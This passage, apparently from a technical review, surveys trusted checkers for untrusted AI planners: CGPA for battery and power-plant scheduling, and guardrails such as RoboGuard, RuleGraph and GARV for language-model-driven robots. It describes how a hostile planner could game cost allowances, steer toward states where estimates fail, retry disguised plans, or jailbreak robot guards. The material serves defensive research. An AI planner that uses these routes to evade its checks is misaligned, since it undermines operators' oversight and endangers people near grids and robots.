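Actions classed as reversible can have permanent results even when their preconditions are true. The rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts to pick something up or put it down. Five of the 58 AKR runs ended with an item lying where the rover couldn't retrieve it. None of these counted as a hazardous action, because the list classes picking up and putting down as reversible.

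Experiments with robot arms show that recovery is much harder once a failure has changed the scene. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which learned controllers had failed during simulated tasks. Six controllers recovered 7% to 57% of the time, depending on the controller and the set of tasks, when the failure had left the scene nearly unchanged and the robot only had to try again. They recovered 0% to 12% of the time when something else now blocked the task. The lunar rover uses different skills, but its planner would face the same problem if the rover knocked something over.

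Requiring a check before every placement would bring back the deadlock. Engineers could instead reserve one support that the planner may never use, so the rover always has a place known to be free. Huang and colleagues plan to add a skill for picking items up from the lunar soil. With that skill, most drops would only cause a delay, provided the fall hasn't broken anything.

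## Electricity schedules drafted by untrusted models and checked step by step

The lunar rover takes from a few seconds to several minutes to check a fact. In electricity scheduling, software can check a plan in under a millisecond, and the slow part is finding a good one.

Grid operators have to decide which power plants to run each hour to meet demand as cheaply as possible. Once a plant starts or stops, it must stay on or off for a minimum time, and its output can change only at a limited rate. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, note that this problem, called unit commitment, is strongly NP-hard, so the time to solve it can grow very steeply with the number of plants. In *Learning to Fix*, by Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), a solver working on a model of the Irish grid took about a minute for an average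 schedule and over 15 minutes for the hardest. A learned predictor produced complete schedules in a fraction of a second, but only 11% of them were feasible.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, keep the trusted solver but call it less often. In their method, certificate-gated prefix acceptance (CGPA), an uncertified planner drafts several actions and trusted software decides how many to carry out. The planner can be a simple rule, a learned policy or a language model. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, had already used quick drafts to speed up AI agents, but kept a draft only if it matched what the slower system chose. CGPA also keeps drafts that differ from the solver's choice, as long as they are safe and cost little more.

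### Two tests for each draft

In the battery version, the planner decides hour by hour when a household battery charges and discharges. Each round goes as follows:

1. The planner drafts the next four actions.
2. A trusted checker simulates them in order and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint, such as the battery's capacity.
3. From the actions before that point, the software takes the longest opening run, or prefix, that also passes a cost test, and carries it out.
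4. If no prefix passes, the trusted solver supplies one action, which the checker also tests.

The cost test is

g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ|V̂(s)|,

where s is the current state, s′ is the state after the prefix and g is the cost of the prefix. V(s) is what the rest of the run would cost if the solver chose every action from s, and V̂(s) is a learned estimate of V(s). The tolerance τ sets how much extra a prefix may cost, as a fraction of that estimate.

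Suppose the estimated cost of the rest of the day is $10.00 and τ is 0.04, so the limit is $10.40.

| Actions kept | Cost of those actions | Estimated cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $9.10 | $10.10 |
| 2 | $2.20 | $8.00 | $10.20 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $7.70 | $10.70 |
| 4 | breaks a constraint | – | – |

The software carries out the first two actions. The third is safe but too expensive, perhaps because it empties the battery just before the evening peak.

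The safety proof is that every action that runs has passed the checker, whatever proposed it, so none breaks a constraint. The proof doesn't depend on the cost estimate or on any fact about the planner. Like the energy store's safety theorem, it doesn't guarantee a good result. Black-Box Simplex also simulates plans before accepting them, but it falls back on a stored plan, whereas CGPA calls a solver.

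When Zhou and colleagues removed the cost test, the battery's planner never needed the solver and broke no constraint, but the runs cost 44.5% more than when the solver was used throughout. With the test, the runs cost only 0.6% more, and the software still made 60% fewer solver calls.

### How the extra cost adds up

A run consists of accepted prefixes and single solver actions. If the estimate were exact, an accepted prefix that starts in state sᵢ and ends in sᵢ₊₁ would cost at most

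V(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁) + τ|V(sᵢ)|.

When these limits are added up over the whole run, the V terms cancel except for the first, V(s₀), which is the solver's own cost for the run. What remains is the extra cost. If the estimate can be wrong by up to ε at either end of a prefix, the bound becomes

J − J_F ≤ Σ_{i∈A} τ|V(sᵢ)| + (2 + τ)ε|A| + Σ_{j∈R} ρⱼ.

J is the actual cost of the run, and J_F is what the run would cost if the solver chose every action. A is the set of accepted prefixes, |A| is their number, and R is the set of solver actions. ρⱼ is the amount, if any, by which solver action j costs more than V predicted. It is zero if the solver always plans to the same end point.

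Suppose a day costs $10 and has three accepted prefixes, which start when the remaining cost is $10, $6 and $3. With τ = 0.04, ε = $0.05 and every ρⱼ zero, the bound on extra cost is 0.04 × 19 + 2.04 × 0.05 × 3, or about $1.07. A 4% tolerance therefore allows nearly 11% in extra cost here, because each prefix gets a new allowance.

A hostile planner could exploit this by writing drafts in which only the first action is acceptable. If the remaining cost falls evenly from $10 to zero over 24 one-hour prefixes, the allowances alone add up to $5, half the day's cost. Engineers could prevent this by keeping a running total of the allowances and calling the solver for every action once the total reaches a fixed budget.

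The ε term is harder to control. Zhou and colleagues measure the estimate's errors on sample states and set an error band that covers a chosen share of them. A theorem then bounds the extra cost with high probability, provided the states met in operation are statistically like the samples. The samples came from runs that the solver controlled, but in operation the planner helps determine which states come up. A hostile planner could steer towards states where the estimate is poor, so this guarantee depends on the planner, although the paper describes all its guarantees as independent of it.

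The theorem also requires error bands with high coverage. A 24-step run has up to 25 states at which a prefix can start or end, so 90% confidence in the whole run requires a band that covers 99.6% of errors at each state. The bands in the paper's calibration tests aimed for 80% and 90%.

*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) describes a stricter alternative that limits the cost relative to a trusted baseline at every step. But to use it, engineers have to know how sharply the costs and the system's behaviour can change from one state to another.

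### Why a learned estimate must not decide what is safe

Zhou and colleagues explain why a single learned test for both cost and safety would lose the guarantee, though it would be simpler. Suppose a battery must never hold less than 1.00 kWh, and a draft would leave it with 0.97. A learned model accurate to within 0.05 kWh might predict 1.01 and accept the draft. An exact calculation rejects the draft, however inaccurate the learned model is.

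This argument applies to estimates used without a safety margin. If the error never exceeded 0.05 kWh, engineers could accept only predictions of at least 1.05 kWh and would reject just a few harmless actions. But learned models rarely have an error limit that holds in every state, and an uncertified planner may reach states where the error is larger, either by chance or by searching for them. An error in the safety estimate can then damage the battery, while an equally large error in the cost estimate makes the operator overpay for a few hours of electricity.

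### Battery tests with good and bad planners

To replace the solver entirely, Zhou and colleagues tried six language models with no training for the task and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Extra cost is measured relative to the solver's schedule.

| Planner | Runs with a violation, unchecked | Extra cost, unchecked | Extra cost with CGPA | Fewer solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42% | 6.8% | 68% |
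| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35% | 3.2% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | – | 2.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | – | 3.2% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learner | 0% | 50.3% | 7.4% | – |

Gemma-4-12B violated constraints in 98% of its runs when its drafts went straight to the battery. With CGPA, no planner caused a violation, as the proof implies.

The reinforcement learner broke no constraints but was still a poor replacement for the solver. Its mean regret (extra cost as a fraction of the solver's cost) fell from 0.503 to 0.074 when CGPA checked its drafts. Similarly, the learners that Pramita and O'Sullivan trained from scratch to schedule power plants switched on about twice as many plants as necessary, and their schedules cost 39–64% more than the best one.

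Larger models did not reliably save more solver calls, so Zhou and colleagues varied the quality of the drafts. A synthetic planner took the solver's action with probability q and a random feasible action otherwise. As q rose from 0 to 1, the reduction in solver calls rose from 24% to 90% and the extra cost fell from 3.1% to 0.2%. The safety guarantee was the same for every q. The race car's skills, by contrast, always allow for the planner's worst possible choices and do not benefit when it makes easier ones.

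### A faster power-plant schedule

Skipping solver calls saves more time when each call is slow. On a 48-step power-plant problem, the solver accounted for about 98% of the computing time, even with a language model writing the drafts. With Qwen3-8B as the planner, CGPA was faster than calling the solver at every step in all 50 runs. On average, it was 2.96 times as fast, at 2.1% extra cost.

The 2.96 is an average of the speed-ups in separate runs, so a few runs with very large speed-ups can raise it a lot. If one run falls from 100 seconds to 50 and another from 10 to 1, the average speed-up is sixfold, although the total time only falls from 110 seconds to 51. The speed-up in total time with Qwen3-8B was 2.02.

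A trivial planner that proposes no change to any plant achieved a speed-up of 1.79 at 1.5% extra cost, with a tolerance of 0.04 compared with the language model's 0.15. With both at 0.04, the language model's speed-up in total time was 1.85, so most of the gain came from the accept-or-solve scheme and little from the language model. The looser tolerance also made the worst cases more expensive. The language model's most expensive run cost 15.5% more than the solver's, while the trivial planner's cost only 1.8% more.

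Other researchers let a model settle some of the on/off decisions and leave the rest to the solver. Fritz and colleagues fixed only the decisions their predictor was confident about. The solver then ran 20.8 times as fast on average, found a feasible schedule in 99.81% of cases, and produced schedules within about 0.5% of the best possible cost. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose which decisions to fix and reports speed-ups of up to 6.7 times. These figures come from different problems, so they don't show which method is faster. In both designs the solver still enforces every constraint, so any schedule it returns satisfies them all. A bad suggestion can still leave the solver with an expensive schedule or none, and neither design has a cost test like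 CGPA's to limit the damage from a hostile model.

### A planner that knows the whole system

Zhou and colleagues also built an adversary with knowledge of the checker, the cost estimate, the simulation and the solver. It could draft any action but could not alter the trusted software. Its actions broke constraints in all 100 battery runs and all 50 power-plant runs when unchecked, but in none under CGPA. The checker rejected every draft, so the solver handled every step, which eliminated the speed gain.

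The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) defines consistency as how well a method performs when the advice it receives is perfect, and robustness as its worst performance when the advice is arbitrarily bad. In the battery tests, CGPA's consistency in terms of speed was a 90% reduction in solver calls, and its robustness was no reduction. A worst-case design can therefore perform well with a helpful planner, as long as the trusted layer evaluates each draft individually instead of fixing its precautions in advance.

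Unlike CGPA, *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives priority to the advice. Its battery controller must stay within a chosen factor of what the advice would achieve, and uses any remaining freedom to guard against bad outcomes. This suits a forecaster that is usually right, but starting from the solver, as CGPA does, is safer when the planner may be hostile.

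The system stays safe whatever the planner does only if operators can meet their deadlines without the speed gain. If the solver takes 30 seconds and a decision is due every hour, a hostile planner can only waste computing time. But if operators use the gain to make a decision every 15 seconds, a hostile planner can make them miss every deadline, so safety then depends on an assumption about the planner.

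A network trained to draft safe but expensive battery schedules raised costs by 57% when unchecked and by 1.4% under CGPA. On the power-plant problem, an attacker that could aim for any cost got drafts accepted that exceeded the nominal allowance, but it caused no violations. A draft can pass the cost test and exceed the allowance only in states where the cost estimate is wrong, so this attacker had probably found some. A hostile planner can therefore raise costs up to the bound, which holds only if ε is accurate.

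### An exact simulation

The checker's verdict can be wrong if its model is inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues added errors of up to 20% of the full range to the checker's predictions for the battery, and no violations occurred. But the planner in that test wasn't trying to exploit the errors. Without errors, it saved 63.5% of solver calls, while the adversary saved none. A planner that deliberately drafted actions right at the limit would be a much harder test.

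Forecasts are another source of error. The trivial planner's accepted prefixes averaged 15 steps, and demand may differ from the forecast well before such a prefix ends. Since a check takes less than half a millisecond, the software could re-simulate the remaining actions at every step with the latest measurements.

Operators of real grids commonly schedule plants with a simplified "DC" model of power flow, and *Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024) explains that they then have to correct the schedule to make it physically feasible. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proves under mild assumptions that a solution of the simplified model never satisfies the full equations. A checker that used the full equations would therefore reject the solver's own actions too, unless the solver also used those equations.

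The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how an assumption in the model can fail. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that it had assumed in its calculations for that day that all plants would follow the rules on voltage control, and that some did not. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, the expert panel found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control. A checker that made the same assumption would have missed the same danger, though neither account involves a learned planner.

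### A solver that always has an answer

CGPA's proof assumes that the solver has a feasible action in every state the system can reach, but checking each step does not ensure this. Suppose two plants can each supply 100 MW, and demand is 90 MW for two hours and then 150 MW. A draft schedule for the first two hours switches one plant off, and that plant must stay off for four hours. Both hours pass the check, but in the third hour the other plant can supply only 100 MW of the 150 MW needed.

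Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this kind of move a safe dead end when a robot's policy makes it. CGPA's cost test might reject the move, since a power shortage should make the estimated cost very high. But safety would then depend on the learned estimate, which the separation of the two tests is meant to prevent.

The sound remedy is to accept a prefix only if it ends in an invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives this condition for a related kind of safety filter. For the two plants, the checker could reject any step that switches one off unless the other can cover the highest demand forecast for the next four hours.

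### Constraints that capture the harm

A checker can enforce only the rules written into it. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write optimisation programs, includes a power-plant case where Qwen3.8-Max left out the start-up limit for the first period. Its schedule had a plant producing 166.88 units where the limit was 140. The benchmark's separate checker caught the mistake, but a checker with the same omission would have passed the schedule, so the planner's model should not also write the checker.

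Scheduling programs often make sure a feasible action exists by allowing a supply shortfall at a price. Pramita and O'Sullivan use a penalty of $12,533 for each megawatt-hour not supplied. With that rule, the solver in the two-plant example has a feasible action, which is to leave 50 MW of demand unmet for an hour at a cost of about $627,000. The outage then counts as an expense, and under CGPA only the learned estimate is left to prevent a power cut. Engineers who regard a power cut as a harm have to forbid it in the exact constraints and make sure that the solver can always avoid one.

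## Robots commanded by language models and the source of their safety rules

Grid operators can list most of what must not happen, but nobody can do that for a robot that takes spoken orders in a hospital or a home, because whether an action does harm often depends on the setting. Suppose a planner tells a robot to pick up a cardboard box, carry it along a corridor and put it down by a door. The robot holds the box firmly, bumps into nobody and sets it down gently. If the door is a fire exit, the robot has blocked it. The robot performed every skill correctly, and the sequence may even satisfy the composition condition if nobody put "exit blocked" in the forbidden set.

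*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* separates action safety, which concerns physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. A skill can easily detect a cliff with a range sensor, but it can't use that sensor to tell a fire exit from a cupboard.

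Harm can also build up over several steps. In an example from *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts bleach in a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. The team inserted 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans and asked six language models to judge the resulting plans. For each model, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful, but some models missed a large share of the harmful plans, and bigger models weren't reliably better.

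*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) does not use such judges. Its benchmark encodes the dangers of 12,279 tasks in advance, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach, so an ordinary program can check each plan. This works for fixed tasks, but a robot in use needs rules for rooms its engineers have never seen.

### Rules from a second language model

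In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the safety rules for each place. Their system, RoboGuard, sits between the planner and the robot and works in two stages.

In the first stage, a trusted language model, separate from the planner, receives a short list of general safety rules and a map of the regions and objects around the robot. It translates them into temporal-logic constraints for that scene. With □ for "always" and ¬ for "not", a general rule about exits and a map that marks door 4 as an exit might produce

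□¬place(box, door 4).

In the second stage, conventional software converts the constraints into an automaton, which steps through the plan and enters a failure state if an action breaks a constraint. If the plan conflicts with the constraints, the software looks for a way to resolve the conflict without changing the constraints.

The trusted model never receives the user's instructions, so instructions that make the planner produce a harmful plan can't make the trusted model permit it. This separation also makes the trusted model's task harder, because it has to account for every hazard in the scene without information about what the robot is about to do.

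Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit. The guard reduced the share of harmful plans that the robot carried out from about 92% to under 3%, although attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew more about the guard.

They also prove that any plan RoboGuard approves satisfies the generated constraints, whatever planner wrote it. The proof does not show that the constraints themselves are correct. Engineers wrote the lunar rover's preconditions in advance, whereas RoboGuard's trusted model writes new constraints for each scene, and nothing in the design checks them. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the general danger that, after a wrong translation into logic, the rest of the system will carry out the wrong task exactly as specified.

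### Constraints that permit the harm

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) found this danger in practice. In the paper's main tests, RoboGuard approved a harmful plan for 13 of 167 instructions. The researchers traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard approved to an incorrect or incomplete constraint.

One instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven on with its door open. The trusted model produced the constraint

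□¬switchoff(oven),

which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. The harmful plan satisfied this constraint, and a plan to make the oven safe would have broken it.

Another instruction was to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet, which disables it. The constraints prohibited switching the detector off but not removing it. They also required the robot to leave the detector on a closet shelf after picking it up, as the attacker wanted. It is unclear why the constraints mentioned the shelf, since RoboGuard's design keeps the instruction away from the model that writes them. If the test setup passed part of the instruction to that model, the test was harder for RoboGuard than one that followed the original design.

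The oven constraint would have passed a syntax check, because the formula is well formed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several stronger checks. One system, SELP, translates an instruction several times and takes a vote, which works well against random errors. If each translation is independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the model is systematically wrong about ovens, most of its translations will contain the same mistake.

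Engineers could also test the generated constraints on a few plans they know are harmful or harmless. A plan that leaves the oven on would have exposed the reversed constraint at once. They would have found the gap in the detector's constraints only if somebody had thought to test for removal.

### Checking at several stages

Taheri and colleagues propose a different design, RuleGraph, which spreads the checks over several stages:

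1. A language model turns six general principles, one of which is to keep pathways and exits clear, into plain-language rules for the scene. It doesn't see the instruction at this point.
2. The model splits the instruction into parts and judges each in the context of the whole, including whether parts that are harmless alone become harmful together.
3. It writes a goal from the acceptable parts, and a separate call to the model checks that the goal is safe.
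4. For each relevant rule, it drafts a plan that reaches the goal and obeys that rule. A program checks that the robot can physically carry out the plan, and another call to the model judges whether the plan obeys the rule.
5. It combines the plans two at a time, repeating the checks, until one plan obeys every rule.

The judge never sees the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

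The tests used two sets of instructions. The RoboGuard benchmark has 70 purely harmful instructions, which the system should refuse. The other set, Compound, has 97 longer instructions, most of which mix legitimate requests with a single harmful one. An attack succeeds if the final plan causes the harm. A task succeeds if the system completes all the legitimate parts and none of the harmful ones, or refuses the whole instruction when no part is legitimate.

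| Defence | Attack success, RoboGuard set | Task success, RoboGuard set | Attack success, Compound | Task success, Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan, one judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

SafePlan, an earlier system, screens the instruction, writes conditions for the plan and checks the plan against them. Like RoboGuard and the single judge, it accepts or rejects an instruction as a whole. This all-or-nothing approach explains most of the gap in task success on Compound, which Taheri and colleagues built to expose this weakness. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, so its safety doesn't come from refusing everything.

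In a harder test on the RoboGuard set, the attacker saw each system's internal decisions after every attempt and revised the instruction accordingly. Attack success rose to 10.0% against RoboGuard and 8.6% against SafePlan but stayed at zero against RuleGraph.

Zero successes in 70 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and that figure applies only to attacks like those tested. Taheri and colleagues don't claim that RuleGraph stops every attack. RuleGraph has no proof like RoboGuard's, because a language model makes the final decision on whether a plan obeys the rules. The software also drops any rule that would make an accepted part of the instruction impossible, so if the model wrongly accepts a harmful part, the software may drop the rule against it. The later check on the goal may still catch the mistake.

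The two designs could be combined. Several stages could check the constraints, and RoboGuard's automaton could then enforce them exactly.

### The route behind a command

Even with a correct constraint, a checker can miss a violation if the plan leaves out some of what the robot will do. Suppose a robot must stay out of a construction area, and its plan is the single command "go to the hall". The navigation software picks the route, and the shortest one goes through the construction area. A checker that processes only the command would not detect this problem.

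RoboGuard's tests used commands that don't specify everything the robot will do. When told to "go to" a place, the robot chooses its own route, and an "inspect" command also sends it to the object. Similarly, a command to put a box down in the hall may not specify whether the box will end up in front of the exit.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, add the missing information before the check. Engineers write an action contract for each command, which lists every route and side effect the command may have on a map of connected regions. If Tr(π) is the set of all event sequences that plan π could produce under these contracts, the plan is safe when

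τ ⊨ φ for every τ in Tr(π),

where τ ⊨ φ means that the sequence τ obeys the safety rule φ.

The search runs over states (v, q, i), where v is the robot's region, q records the history that the safety rule depends on, and i is the position in the plan. From each state, the program follows every move that the contract permits and updates v, q and i. If it reaches a state in which q marks a violation, it reports the route as a counterexample. If it finds a way to complete the plan and no violation is reachable, it certifies the plan.

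Suppose the robot starts in a lobby, and two equally short routes lead to the hall, one through the construction area and one through a corridor. From (lobby, no violation, 1), the search reaches (construction area, violation, 1) and records a counterexample. It also reaches (corridor, no violation, 1) and then (hall, no violation, 2), which completes the plan. The contract permits either route, so the plan is not certified, even if the navigation software would normally choose the corridor.

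If the system can force the navigation software to follow a particular route, GARV removes the violating states and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the rest to find the path with the lowest total weight. It returns the corridor route. If the system can't control the route, the robot might not follow a safe one even if it exists, so GARV withholds the certificate.

The number of combined states is at most |V||Q|(m + 1), where |V| is the number of regions, |Q| is the number of values of q, and m is the number of commands. For example, a map of 100 regions, a rule with two values of q and a plan of three commands give at most 800 combined states.

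### Tests on maps

Das and colleagues first tried GARV on 28 hand-written cases. It exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected both openly unsafe ones.

They then tested 14 cases in which a language-model planner called SPINE wrote the plans and RoboGuard wrote the constraints. RoboGuard produced the intended constraint on all four maps, so these cases test the hidden routes separately from the rule errors in RuleGraph's tests. RoboGuard's checker blocked two unsafe plans but accepted two others whose routes crossed the construction area. Five plans were safe. The checker gave no verdict on the remaining five because it and SPINE used different formats for the "inspect" command. A robot in use should treat such an error as a rejection of the plan.

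In another 160 comparisons on small maps, GARV's results matched those of a program that listed every possible route. The team also tested GARV on 30 larger maps, each with a forbidden region on the shortest route, using three limits on route length per map. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 tests, and the other 18 had no safe route within the limit. On maps of 100 regions, allowing four extra moves raised the number with a safe route from six in ten to all ten, and the median checking time from about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds.

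For a region that is always forbidden, deleting it from the map and finding the shortest remaining route is much simpler than GARV and did as well in all 90 tests. GARV is more useful for rules that depend on history, such as "don't enter the laboratory before passing the checkpoint", because deleting the laboratory would also prevent a permitted visit. GARV can also certify every route that the navigation software might take, which a search for one good route doesn't do.

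All these tests used fixed maps and no physical robot. Das and colleagues list what would invalidate a certificate, including a missing connection, an outdated map and an undocumented side effect. SPINE also updates the map as the robot explores, so it could supply a wrong map, like the delivery robot's planner. If SPINE removed the label "construction area", both RoboGuard and GARV would approve the route.

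### Three layers of probabilities

Many questions of meaning have no exact test, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* for contracts that hold with a stated probability. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

They divide safety into layers by when the relevant information becomes available. Before the robot moves, a user layer can check whether the plan follows the instructions, policies and ethical rules. Once the robot has sensor readings, an operational layer can check whether it is certified for the current conditions, and might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer controls its speed, distance and force. No single check is enough, because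 the conditions along the route aren't known before the robot starts, and waiting until they are known would be too late to stop an unauthorised plan from starting. They conclude that at least three separately certified layers are necessary, with each layer's guarantee serving as an assumption for the next.

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Then

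P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2,

however the layers' failures are related. The exact value is

P(safe) = p_U · p_O|U · p_F|OU,

where each factor after the first is the probability that a layer works given that the earlier ones did. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the lower bound is 0.77. With conditional values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the last two layers, the product is about 0.86.

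The paper also mislabels an upper bound as a tighter lower bound. The formula adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, which counts the cases in which all three fail one time too many. In the example it gives 0.830, more than the 0.826 that the paper calculates as exact from the same inputs. Engineers who used it as a guarantee would overstate the robot's safety.

### A planner that searches for failures

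These probabilities, like the error bands for CGPA's cost estimate, may not hold once a hostile planner influences which cases come up. If the user layer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, a planner that finds one can submit it every time.

A planner that can keep trying may get a disguised plan approved without first identifying the weak spot. If each disguised plan has a 5% chance of approval, independently of the others, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts gets through. Requiring a person to step in after a set number of rejections would lower that chance.

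Bensalem and colleagues cite evidence that leading language models failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain when people asked directly, and 70.72% when the wording was adversarial. The paper nevertheless sets p_O at 0.90 for non-adversarial conditions, because it assumes that a purpose-built checker replaces the raw language model. If that checker failed as often on adversarial requests as those models did, the lower bound would fall from 0.77 to about 0.16, even if the other two layers were unaffected.

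The layers might well share failures, because one language model may serve several of them and every layer receives the same plan. Bensalem and colleagues reply that shared failures make the bounds too cautious rather than wrong, so the remaining task is to tighten them. They also suggest building the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's motion and using different language models elsewhere, though they acknowledge that leading models share much of their training data.

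Their reply is right if the individual failure rates stay fixed. Each of their layers prevents a different kind of harm, so the robot is safe only if all of them work. If two such layers each fail 10% of the time, the robot is safe 81% of the time if they fail independently and 90% of the time if they always fail together. For repeated checks against the same harm, as in RuleGraph, failing together makes the robot less safe. Harm gets through only if every check fails, and for two checks that each fail 10% of the time, this happens 1% of the time if they fail independently and 10% of the time if they always fail together. RuleGraph's tests used the same language model at every stage, so its stages may be less independent than they look.

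The reply doesn't cover a planner that raises the failure rates. One misleading plan could make several layers unreliable at once, and the bound would then be based on rates that no longer apply. Bensalem and colleagues say their paper is mainly about safety and discusses security only briefly, so it doesn't claim to solve this problem.

They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where these are achievable, but defend the use of probabilities by arguing that language models are too unpredictable, and sensors too imperfect, for such a guarantee on a whole system. The point about sensors is sound. The planner's unpredictability is a weaker reason, since Black-Box Simplex can check any command without predicting what the controller will propose. A yes-or-no guarantee becomes difficult when the checker is itself a language model, or when nobody can state the rule exactly.

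Probability estimates are most reliable for events that the planner can't influence, such as random sensor noise. When a language model judges a plan, the relevant figure is its failure rate on the worst plan the planner could submit, and nobody knows how to measure that.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the judgement. They could mark a keep-clear zone in front of every fire exit and program the robot's placing skill not to put anything down there. The skill then needs only the robot's position, and the box won't block an exit however the planner labels it.
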